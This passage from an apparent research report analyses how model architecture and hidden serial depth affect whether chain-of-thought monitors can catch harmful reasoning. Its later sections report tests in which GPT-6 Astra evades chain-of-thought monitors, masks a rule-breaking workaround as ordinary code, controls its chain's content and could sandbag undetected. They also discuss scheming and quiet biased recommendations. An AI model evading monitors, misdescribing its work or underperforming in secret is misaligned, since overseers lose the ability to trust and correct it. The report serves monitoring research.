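Here h is the previous top-layer vector, e is the vector for the written token, and W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights. The function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through. A reader sees normal text, but the model also passes a full-width hidden vector from one token to the next. This adds less than one per cent to the computation per token.

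Training such a model directly would be slow, because each position would have to wait for the one before it. Wang and colleagues instead process the whole text several times. After each pass, they shift the top-layer vectors one position to the right and use them in the inputs for the next pass. They use only single passes for the first three-quarters of training, so a developer could start from a partly trained standard model. When they added only two-pass training after that, the model became unstable once the feedback continued for more passes than it had been trained on. Using three passes for three per cent of the batches kept it stable, even over 1,000 passes.

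Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the best 400-billion-token model solved 70.7 per cent of GSM8K problems with feedback during writing. A standard model trained on the same amount of text, with about two-thirds of the computation, solved 68.4 per cent. Before the instruction training, the feedback models often wrote shorter reasoning than they did with the feedback turned off. This shortening weakened once the models had learned from examples or seen some in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating the fully written reasoning style of standard models.

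They also claim that the design adds no asymptotic serial depth during writing, since an L-layer model takes about T × L layer-steps to write T tokens with or without feedback. This is true of total depth but not of hidden depth. In a standard model, a path of that length must pass through a written token every L steps. In a full-bandwidth transformer, it can pass through hidden vectors the whole way. D therefore rises from L to about T × L, as in a continuous latent chain, though the amount of visible text may not change.

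One of their tests suggests that the trained models use little of this depth. They took four written solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's cached vectors by running the text through the network several times, processing all the tokens in parallel on each pass. Three passes brought the error down to about 1.2 per cent, close to the error from rounding alone, and the model's most likely next token matched the original 99.88 per cent of the time. A hidden path can cross only two boundaries between tokens in three passes, so three passes could not have reproduced the vectors so well if longer paths had mattered much. But these were small models trained mainly to predict text, and training that rewards correct answers over long responses might teach a model to use more of the depth.

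*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) widens the channel further by letting each position read the previous position's final state as well as separate outputs from inside that position's layers.

### Deciding which tokens end a hidden path

These designs make it harder to say where a hidden path stops. A full-bandwidth transformer writes English words but also passes on other information. Abstract chain of thought trains a model to reason in new tokens that never had a human meaning. The model passes on very few bits at each step, but a person can't read them.

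Sheffield and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule for deciding which points in a computation count as readable. They call such a point a natural-language-rooted node, and it has to meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, which may include code or images as well as text.
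- Later changes have not added outputs whose meaning did not come from that material, apart from a few markers with a clear function, such as one for the end of a text.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the outputs as a different kind of data.

The second condition excludes abstract chains of thought, the vectors in COCONUT, and soft thinking, which feeds the model a blend of the vectors for several possible words, weighted by their probabilities. The third condition covers cases in which the tokens are ordinary words but the model uses them in an unfamiliar way. For example, a model might choose several words at once and add their vectors to make its next input, and nothing in written language corresponds to such a sum.

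The third condition also closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn hidden vectors into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into vectors. If the passages were long enough to preserve nearly all the information in the vectors, the system would still have a hidden chain, even though it passed through words. Under the rule, these words don't interrupt the path, because the first network was trained to encode vectors in them.

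Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send error signals backwards through a readable output, the way it does through the vectors inside a network. The resulting small adjustments could make the output more useful to the next layer without preserving its meaning to humans. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't send error signals through the chosen tokens, since it treats each one as a fixed action to reward or discourage.

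Under this rule, if ordinary training gradually turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and D doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate depth before training starts, when nobody knows how legible the reasoning will be. Training a model to do several written steps within one pass also leaves D unchanged, since it shortens the text without changing the layers. A low D therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as human language, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow that reasoning.

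They also consider a simpler rule, under which a hidden path would end wherever the model passes on only a few bits at a time, whatever those bits mean. Outsiders could apply this rule without knowing how the developer trained the model. But it would count abstract chains of thought as readable, and these could be very hard to monitor.

### Memory and text diffusion

The same rule applies to information that a model keeps between conversations. If an assistant saves notes in ordinary text, each note ends the hidden path and D stays at the depth of one pass, but if it saves vectors and reads them back later, the path continues. A 60-layer model that passed a vector through 20 conversations could build up a hidden path of 1,200 layer-steps, even if its chain of thought within each conversation were perfectly readable. A hidden path can also build up across a group of agents that send each other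 vectors instead of text.

Some experimental models also update their own weights while they work on a response, a technique called test-time training. By default, Sheffield and colleagues count these updates as part of the hidden path, because a model could store results in its weights and retrieve them in its first layer. They admit that counting the simplest versions is debatable, since those models aren't trained to store reasoning that way. They are more worried about versions in which an outer round of training optimises the updates themselves. Training between responses doesn't count, because it isn't part of the system's work on a task.

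Text diffusion models start with a block of blank or random positions and revise the whole block over several steps, instead of adding one token at a time. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, only tokens and blanks pass from one step to the next, so the hidden path ends at each draft and D is the depth of one step. Other diffusion models carry vectors from step to step, either in place of the draft or alongside it. Such a model with 60 layers and 50 steps would have a hidden path of 3,000 layer-steps.

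Google's DiffusionGemma is one of the models that carry vectors alongside the draft. Engels and colleagues argue that researchers can often work out what these vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such work but doubt that it can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow. They also suspect that token-only diffusion models will be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning, because these models revise the whole text at once and their early drafts may look garbled. Their rule still assigns these models a low depth, so it may overstate how easy they are to monitor.

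### How depth has changed so far

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula in the units of their own method:

D ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the vectors, n is the number of tokens in the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a D of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. As with Gemma 3, extra layers raise D far more than wider vectors or a longer context.

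Developers have made models much larger without adding many layers, so the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They don't know the depths of closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth. They expect slow growth to continue as long as developers keep scaling up standard transformers.

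Looping can exceed this trend without a large model. Huginn has only 3.5 billion parameters, but the formula gives it a depth D of about 10,700 at 32 loops and 21,100 at 64, ignoring small differences in its layers. Carrying state between tokens increases D far more. If the 60-layer model ran a latent chain of 1,000 steps, its D would be 4.9 million, nearly 300 times the highest figure for an open model that writes out its reasoning.

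## Exchange rates measured in trained models

D is the depth a design allows, but a trained model may use only part of it. Researchers test how much a model can work out without writing by removing its chain of thought and seeing how hard a question it can still answer. *Think Fast*, a report from June 2026, did this for a range of frontier models and gave each result as a no-CoT time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning.

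### How *Think Fast* measures unwritten reasoning

The benchmarks in the suite cover school and competition maths, science questions, abstract puzzles, chess, sudoku, crosswords, programming, secret codes and the detection of sabotage by other AI systems. Most require a single-token answer, so the model makes one forward pass after reading the question and cannot write down intermediate results. The main horizon excludes the six benchmarks that require a longer answer, such as a program, because a model could work things out while writing it.

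Reasoning models also tend to write a hidden chain of thought before they answer. When the researchers later tested GPT-6 Astra, they told it to answer from recall, set its reasoning effort to low, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens.

Each question has an estimate of how long it takes a person. The researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate against that time, after correcting for lucky guesses:

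p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, meaning the value of t at which p is one half, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The best models in June had a horizon of just over three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* also measures the horizon by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, uses on the same question, and the best models reached roughly 1,500 tokens. The horizon had doubled about every 373 days in human time and every 437 days in tokens, and both rates have wide intervals.

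Neither human time nor o3-mini's token count measures serial depth. A person may take ten minutes over a long sum that a network does mostly in parallel, and the token count depends on how verbose o3-mini is. A wordier reference model would raise the token horizon of every model tested, even though the tested models had not changed.

### Why one pass can replace 1,500 tokens

A network that copied a 1,500-token chain step by step would need about 1,500 forward passes' worth of extra depth. The tested models answered in a single pass, so by the bound, S is no more than D for any type of question they can reliably answer. The task itself did not require o3-mini to write those tokens.

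Some of the saving comes from recall. A model whose training data included a theorem, a standard trick or a similar problem can retrieve in a few layers what another model has to derive. Recall also makes the horizon harder to interpret, because a question that takes a person half an hour may require no reasoning from such a model.

Parallel work accounts for more of the exchange rate. A chain of thought is sequential, so a model has to write out eight cases one after another, whereas it can try all eight at the same time inside its layers. Pointer doubling is an extreme example.

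The chains are also longer than they need to be. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled many chains from the same model for each question. The shortest chains were 25 to 50 per cent shorter than a randomly chosen one, and on maths benchmarks they were correct more often, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. If o3-mini's chains vary as much, its shortest chains would use 750 to 1,125 tokens on questions that take it 1,500.

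*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) finds that each question has a threshold number of tokens below which a given model fails, and that the length of the reasoning matters much more than how the model shortens it. This threshold resembles the minimum T in the bound, but it depends on what the model has learned, so it can change when the model improves.

Better models seem to need shorter chains. Gan, Hao and Liu (2025), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, argue that each model has a best chain length, because a chain can be too short to reach the answer or so long that accuracy suffers. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, they found that larger and stronger models converged on shorter chains. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts the same trend from theory, with the best length inversely proportional to the number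 of dimensions of the task that the model's internal state captures. Neither result isolates depth, because larger models are also wider and store more knowledge.

### What the layer counts suggest

Using open-weight models, whose layer counts are public, *Think Fast* estimates that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon.

If that rate held over a wider range, the horizon would grow roughly as the number of layers to the power 2.6 (log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.64). Doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, and quadrupling them would multiply it by nearly forty. Under the linear accounting, doubling D only doubles the serial work a model can do in one pass.

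These figures don't contradict the bound, because they measure minutes of human work, not serial steps. On a task that suits pointer doubling, two extra layers quadruple the number of links a model can follow, and a person would need four times as long to follow them by hand. A suite that mixes such tasks with recall and serial puzzles could well produce a steep curve.

The estimate may also credit layers with gains that come from elsewhere. The researchers say that the open-weight experiments had several confounders and that they are not very confident in the precise number. Developers rarely add layers alone. Gemma 3 27B has 2.4 times as many layers as the 1B model, which at this rate would give it ten times the horizon, but it also has about 27 times as many parameters. If the horizon did not depend on depth and grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.7, it would also be ten times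 as long.

A cleaner experiment would train models that differ only in the number of layers and test them without a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal did something close to this on the shuffling task, where adding layers helped far more than adding width. For the mixture of tasks in *Think Fast*, the factor of 1.3 describes how horizons and layer counts have risen together in existing models. A developer can't use it to predict how doubling the layers of a particular model would change its horizon.

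The estimate is even less certain for looped models. Repeating a layer adds no weights to store more facts or methods, so repeated layers probably add less to the horizon than the same number of new layers.

### GPT-6 Astra without its chain of thought

Astra, which is probably a looped transformer, came out three months later, and its unwritten reasoning immediately drew attention. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". The *Think Fast* researchers then ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks.

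Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The gains were very uneven, as these scores in per cent show.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| N-hop lookup | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles | 1 | 55 |
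| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3 | 15 |

These scores make it hard to give Astra a single horizon. Fitting the curve requires some tasks that the model usually fails, and those should be the ones that take people a long time. But Astra gets nearly everything right on some benchmarks that take people a long time, and it fails most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which take people a few minutes.

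A direct fit to the 31 single-token benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve is so shallow that this number means little. With a = 0.276, it predicts that Astra would solve only 80 per cent of one-minute tasks, yet still solve a fifth of tasks that take a person 375 hours. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, the median estimate was 7.2 hours, and the interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the length of any task in the suite.

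### Ten benchmarks that do not exist

To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The fitted horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to an hour. As another check, they dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied. This gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tasks Astra does best. They concluded that the horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

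The middle estimate in that range depends on how many benchmarks they invented. The table shows it for two choices of the shortest imaginary task.

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Shortest is 2 hours | Shortest is 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |

The researchers defend the zeros by pointing to Astra's low scores on puzzles. Astra would presumably fail longer versions of these puzzles. The researchers also say that a no-CoT horizon of 32 hours seems implausible.

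One critic replied that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on a two-hour benchmark, and that a 60 per cent success rate on new two-to-four-hour tasks would not be surprising. The critic thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall with task length as the curve assumes. If it did have one, the critic would put it somewhere above 8 minutes.

The objection holds for the upper limit, which is an hour only because of scores that the researchers made up. The lower limit is much more robust, since it stayed between 6 and 13 minutes whatever scores they added. That is at least twice GPT-5.5's estimate of 3.0 minutes, although GPT-5.5's interval is wide enough to include it.

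With the 18.7-minute figure, Astra's horizon is about six times that of GPT-5.5. At one doubling every 373 days, a rise of that size should have taken 2.7 years. The layer estimate predicts the same rise for a model with twice the depth, but the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI has compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's and has not given GPT-5.5's.

The horizon also doesn't show how much Astra varies from task to task. The researchers could fit a separate curve for 16 of the benchmarks. The horizons for these benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from an agent's actions, and half are below three minutes.

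### Counting hops

The time a task takes a human reflects a mix of recall, parallel work and serial work, so the number of dependent steps is a clearer measure of hidden serial reasoning. In the suite's n-hop lookup task, a model follows a chain of links, and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten hops. When all the links are in the prompt, pointer doubling can follow ten hops in four rounds instead of ten serial steps. The perfect score therefore shows that Astra can do the task within its layers, but not that it took ten serial steps.

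Questions about facts are harder to shorten in this way. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought* (2026), Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains of facts, and gave each at least 20 times to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The interface showed zero reasoning tokens for every answer. One question starts from Belgrade's airport. The model has to recall which inventor the airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions don't mention Belgrade, so the model has to identify the city first.

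| What the question gives instead of the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it names Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70 and 62 per cent could be due to chance, but the overall fall is clear. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three.

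The contrast with n-hop lookup makes sense if we think of the locked trail. To use pointer doubling here, a model would have to recall the airport of every capital and the namesake of every airport before it knew which ones it needed. It is more likely to retrieve the facts in order, and each retrieval has to finish in a lower layer than the next one. A standard transformer can use a fact stored in a given layer only if it has worked out by then that it needs that fact. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can use a fact on a later pass that it wasn't ready to use on an earlier one.

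Subramani suggests looping as an explanation for Astra's results, and thinks it may help hidden reasoning more than the added depth alone implies. OpenAI attributes the change to a more intelligent model. Subramani finds that explanation inadequate because some specific mechanism has to carry out the extra steps. Raschka thinks most of Astra's performance probably comes from better training methods and data. Better training could also supply a mechanism, for example by storing facts in several layers or teaching the model shortcuts. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these explanations without a version of Astra trained the same way but without loops.

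Subramani began the test because a 30-minute horizon seemed hard to reconcile with Astra's modest depth, and suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark problems. Astra's good results on newly written questions made it less likely that such training fully explained the horizon. The results also gave a different picture of Astra's limits, since it often misses questions that a person who already knows the facts could answer in less than two minutes.

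### Filler tokens

*Think Fast* also tested whether Astra could use empty positions, by adding filler to the end of the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to N, which contain no information about the problem. Astra's score on competition maths was 77.1 per cent without filler and rose with N until it levelled off.

| Filler numbers added | Change in score on competition maths |
|---|---|
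| 10 | +2.1 points |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

The interval for the gain with 500 numbers is 10.0 to 14.6 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. It closes more than half of the gap between Astra's original score and a perfect one. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as 3.7 points on science questions with 500 numbers. On a set of questions about strategic scheming, filler lowered the score, by 14.2 points with ten numbers.

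*Let’s Think Dot by Dot* reported that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common question-answering and maths benchmarks with filler tokens than without them, but cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

Filler adds parallel computation and leaves D unchanged, so Astra must have lacked room for parallel work on many of the maths problems it failed. The main estimate of the horizon comes from prompts without filler, so on maths it understates what Astra can do without any readable reasoning. An exchange rate that counts only layers and written tokens leaves out parallel computation. A model could write 500 numbers as filler in its chain of thought, and a monitor would learn nothing from them about how the model solved the problem.

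### Trading layers for hidden steps

All these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways. In a more controlled experiment, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained small models that differed only in the number of layers and the number of extra steps between written tokens.

Huang and colleagues used models that feed the top-layer vector from each token into the computation for the next, much as a full-bandwidth transformer does. They added what they call thought tokens, which are extra passes through the layers that the model makes after reading a token and before predicting the next one. Each extra pass takes the model's own hidden vector as input. With one thought token per token read, the model therefore applies as many layers as a model twice as deep, and with two, as many as a model three times as deep.

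They scored the models in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A lower score is better.

| Model | 16-layer version | 20-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| No thought tokens | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| One thought token | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| Twice the layers | 0.780 | 0.741 |
| Two thought tokens | 0.776 | 0.736 |
| Three times the layers | 0.771 | 0.731 |

Tripling the layers of the 16-layer version improves the score by 0.027. Adding two thought tokens instead improves it by 0.022, or 81.5 per cent as much. In the 20-layer version, two thought tokens give 83.9 per cent of the gain from tripling the layers. One thought token gives 83.3 per cent of the gain from doubling the layers in the 16-layer version and 95.2 per cent in the 20-layer version. The models with thought tokens take about as long to produce each word as the deeper models, but have roughly half as many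 parameters with one thought token and a third as many with two.

For this kind of task, another pass through the same layers helps nearly as much as another full set of layers. That is close to the one-for-one rate of the copying constructions and far from the factor of 1,500 in *Think Fast*. The difference is unsurprising because both sides of the trade here apply layers the same number of times, while o3-mini's tokens include recall, repetition and work that a network can do in parallel.

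Thought tokens became less effective relative to layers as the number of tokens or the amount of training data increased. Models trained with a fixed number of thought tokens scored 0.779 bits per byte with two, three or four of them, so the third and fourth added nothing. A model trained with up to two thought tokens got worse when it ran with more, from 0.776 with two to 0.787 with four. The advantage of real layers over one thought token grew from 0.003 bits per byte with the least training data to 0.006 with the most.

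In the same experiment, doubling the layers of an ordinary 16-layer transformer without the feedback improved the score from 0.818 to 0.798, and running the original layers twice improved it to 0.804. Two loops therefore gave 70 per cent of the gain from doubling the layers, and 67 per cent in the 20-layer version. With three loops the shares were 66 and 63 per cent. This supports the suspicion that loops raise the no-CoT horizon more slowly than new layers do, at least in models of this size.

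This study supports only limited conclusions about written reasoning, for two reasons. First, Huang and colleagues measured the rate on ordinary text, where most words don't depend on a long calculation, and did not test whether it is the same on reasoning tasks. Second, a thought token is a hidden vector, so it adds to D instead of T. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer swaps one kind of hidden computation for another, and a monitor can't read either kind.

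### More loops with the chain left in place

A deeper model could write less, but may not unless it is trained to. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two Ouro models with eight loops instead of the usual four, which raised the larger model's effective depth from 192 to 384 layers. Doubling the depth would roughly halve the minimum number of written tokens on any long serial task.

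The models wrote about as much as before. Across eight sets of questions, the larger model's average output fell from 3,489 tokens to 3,459, and the smaller model's rose from 3,745 to 4,177. Accuracy barely changed. The larger model wrote 16 per cent less on logic puzzles but 27 per cent more on questions about legal judgments. In all these tests, the prompt gave the model a hint and told it not to reveal that it had used the hint, which may have affected how much it wrote.

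Both models had learned to write their chains at four loops, and nothing rewarded them for writing less at eight. The measured exchange rate was therefore close to zero, although the extra depth might have allowed shorter chains after further training. Conversely, a developer can shorten the chain through training without changing the architecture.

### A smaller model that writes more

A developer can also make the trade in the other direction and have the model write more. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models of different sizes at different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. It measured how well a monitor that reads the chain of thought could detect properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint in the prompt had changed its answer.

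Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The researchers also found that a developer who plans to run a large model at low effort could often match its ability by running a smaller model at higher effort, and a monitor could learn more from the smaller model's reasoning. However, the smaller model writes so many more tokens that it uses more computation in total. The researchers call this extra computation a monitorability tax.

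This is the most practical of the measured trades because it compares models at equal ability and scores what the monitor can learn from the text. The smaller models have fewer parameters as well as fewer layers, and may write more because they store less knowledge, so the comparison does not give a rate in tokens per layer. The trade is also unavailable on tasks that the small model cannot do however long its chain of thought. The developer then has to choose between using the larger model and not doing the task.

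## Whether the bound gives a monitor a usable guarantee

A monitor would like a guarantee that a model cannot carry out a long piece of harmful reasoning without leaving readable text behind. The bound T ≥ S/D − 1 looks like a good basis for one, because it holds however the developer trained the model. But to get from the bound to the guarantee, we need four premises:

- The monitor knows the model's hidden serial depth D, or at least a figure that D cannot exceed.
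- The reasoning that worries the monitor has a task depth S far larger than D.
- The tokens that the bound forces the model to write are legible.
- The monitor can work out from those tokens what the model is doing.

If any of these is false, the guarantee fails.

### Whether outsiders can know D

The premise about D is the easiest to satisfy. Anyone can calculate an upper limit on an open-weight model's depth from its published design, and an overestimate weakens the guarantee without invalidating it. Sheffield and colleagues think today's consumer AI models can do this calculation reasonably well if given the method and the architecture's details. The calculation requires only the design, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings, so a developer can do it before training starts.

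Outsiders depend on the company to disclose a closed model's depth. OpenAI has compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's but has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company has a figure for Astra's depth to use in the bound.

A looped model's depth changes with its settings, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth actually used. They add that it would also be useful to know the greatest depth at which the model could easily run and still perform well.

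Even an accurate D can leave out something important. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents in a multi-agent system could share parts of their cached vectors, which might allow a worrying amount of unreadable communication while adding little to the depth. A developer can also train a shallow model to imitate a deep one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the shallow model might then learn skills it could not have developed by itself, even though its depth would still be low. They want companies to disclose this kind of training.

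### Whether harmful reasoning is long

Sheffield and colleagues argue that some of the most dangerous things a model could do seem to need a lot of serial thought. Their examples include plotting to disempower humanity and performing well in training to gain power later. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it may have to develop one, find the problems and revise it, and each revision depends on the last. If this takes more than D steps, some of it has to pass through the text. Sheffield and colleagues hope this is true of many dangerous actions, but they say that models can do some bad things without much hidden serial reasoning.

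Nobody has estimated S for any such plan, and it would have to be large for the bound to help. For Gemma 3 27B, whose D is 11,662, a plan of 50,000 steps would guarantee only four written tokens. If a monitor needs at least 100 tokens to recognise a plan, the bound guarantees that many only when S is more than 100 × 11,662, or about 1.17 million steps. For a model twice as deep, S would have to be more than 2.3 million.

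Much harmful reasoning is probably far shorter than that. A model may need only one step to decide to tell a customer what he wants to hear or to put little effort into a task. A model whose training data included many accounts of a certain kind of fraud can also recall how the fraud works instead of deriving it, and recall takes few layers.

A limit on the length of each hidden computation also doesn't limit how many there are. If Gemma 3 27B writes 10,000 tokens while repairing a program, each pass can include up to 11,662 hidden steps, for a total of up to about 117 million. A purchasing assistant could slightly favour one supplier in each of 500 recommendations, judging each case from the documents in front of it without a long argument or a result carried over from an earlier case. Each biased choice would fit easily within one pass, but together they could cost a company a lot of money.

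The bound also counts every token in the chain, whatever its subject. Once a model has written 10,000 tokens about a repair, it has met the minimum for any other task of up to 10,001 × D steps. The count alone therefore can't show that a second, unwanted task would produce text of its own. The monitor would also have to know that the words about the repair mean what they appear to mean.

### Whether the forced tokens are legible

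The derivation of the bound uses only the facts that a written token depends on the computation before it and that the next forward pass takes it as input. The minimum number of tokens would therefore be the same if the model reasoned in a language nobody else had learned. The theorems guarantee that the tokens carry information, but not that this information matches what the text appears to say.

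Each token in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example model carries at most about 17.2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. At that rate, the 85 tokens that Gemma 3 27B must write for the million-step task carry at most about 1,460 bits, however the information is encoded. Gemma's vocabulary is a different size, but this changes the total little because doubling a vocabulary adds only one bit per token.

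Ordinary English carries much less than the maximum. The small language models in the experiment with thought tokens predicted text at roughly 0.75 bits per byte. If a token averages four characters, 85 tokens of English have 340 characters and carry about 255 bits, roughly a sixth of the maximum. To pass on more than that, a model has to write a longer chain or use a denser style than ordinary English. Training that rewards short chains favours the denser style.

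Chains of thought are readable today because of how developers train models, and depth contributes little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a model first learns to predict human writing, so it learns to use words roughly as people do. This argument weakens as other kinds of training gain influence. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards a chain for leading to the right answer, whether or not anyone can follow it. In early 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning had so far shaped the chain less than the original training on text, but warned that this could change if developers scaled it up significantly.

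By September there was some sign of a change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its testers could generally understand the raw chain of thought, but phrases with no clear meaning were more common. They expected some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense to a reader with the right context. OpenAI's own tests found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a complex task needs inside unrelated text.

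The legibility premise therefore mostly holds for Astra, but less well than for earlier models. The institute studied only single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra may become harder to read in the later steps of a long task, where an agent has the most opportunity to do damage.

A monitor also needs access to the chain of thought, without which even a perfect guarantee about it offers no protection. The institute relied partly on summaries of Astra's reasoning from OpenAI's public interface, and on long simulated cybersecurity tasks up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing.

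Sheffield and colleagues describe a way to test whether a model relies only on the ordinary meaning of its words. A second program rewrites the chain every few steps, keeping only what a person would understand from it. For example, if the chain contains a 20-digit number with no clear origin, the program could replace it with a random one. If the model performs just as well with the rewritten chain, it probably doesn't depend on anything that people can't read.

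Results from such tests are mixed. Sheffield and colleagues cite a 2026 study by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed words that expressed doubt. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a base model on either the original reasoning of one of its Mythos models or a reworded version. Performance was similar with both. Frequent rewording would make a model much more expensive to run, so it is more practical as an occasional check than as a permanent safeguard.

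A developer could also reward the model for writing clear English. Sheffield and colleagues are inclined to advise against this, because the text might look clearer but give a less accurate account of the model's reasoning.

### Whether the monitor understands the text

A monitor may be able to read every sentence of a chain and still not understand the model's method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a readable point in a computation shows only part of its state at that moment and doesn't explain the method. For example, a list of the boxes that a model opened doesn't explain why it opened them. The bound doesn't require a chain to include explanations, though in practice chains often do, because models learned to reason from people who explained themselves.

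OpenAI ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on Astra. On average, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths, though the gap was smaller for longer chains. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and some were empty or nearly empty. This fits the theory, since a model that can do more reasoning in one pass can leave more of it unwritten.

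But length didn't explain all of the gap. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while even long chains gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Another test used coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule. Astra often described its workaround as a normal way to organise the code, while Sol said more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment. Either way, a monitor could read the text and still draw the wrong conclusion.

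A related concern is how much control a model has over what it writes in its chain. Earlier research by OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains even when they knew about a monitor, and that they had less control the longer they reasoned. Astra is much better at controlling its chain. The tests give the model a problem and an arbitrary rule for the chain, such as writing only in lowercase. The table shows how often each model followed the rule in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

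| Model | Chains that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra followed the rule 93 per cent of the time and Sol 48 per cent. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to name a historical official while thinking about something else. It wrote a few lines about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right name. It could write about anything because recalling a name doesn't require a chain of thought. On a task with S well above D, at least some tokens have to carry intermediate results, so the model has less freedom over the rest.

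OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection while doing something harmful in a simulated setting. Astra escaped monitors that read only its chain of thought much more often than Sol did. Monitors that also saw its actions caught far more of the harmful behaviour, but they were much less reliable when that behaviour was deliberate underperformance, since a poor result can look like an honest failure. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

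OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is close to the guarantee that the bound seemed to provide, but it comes from testing one model rather than from a theorem.

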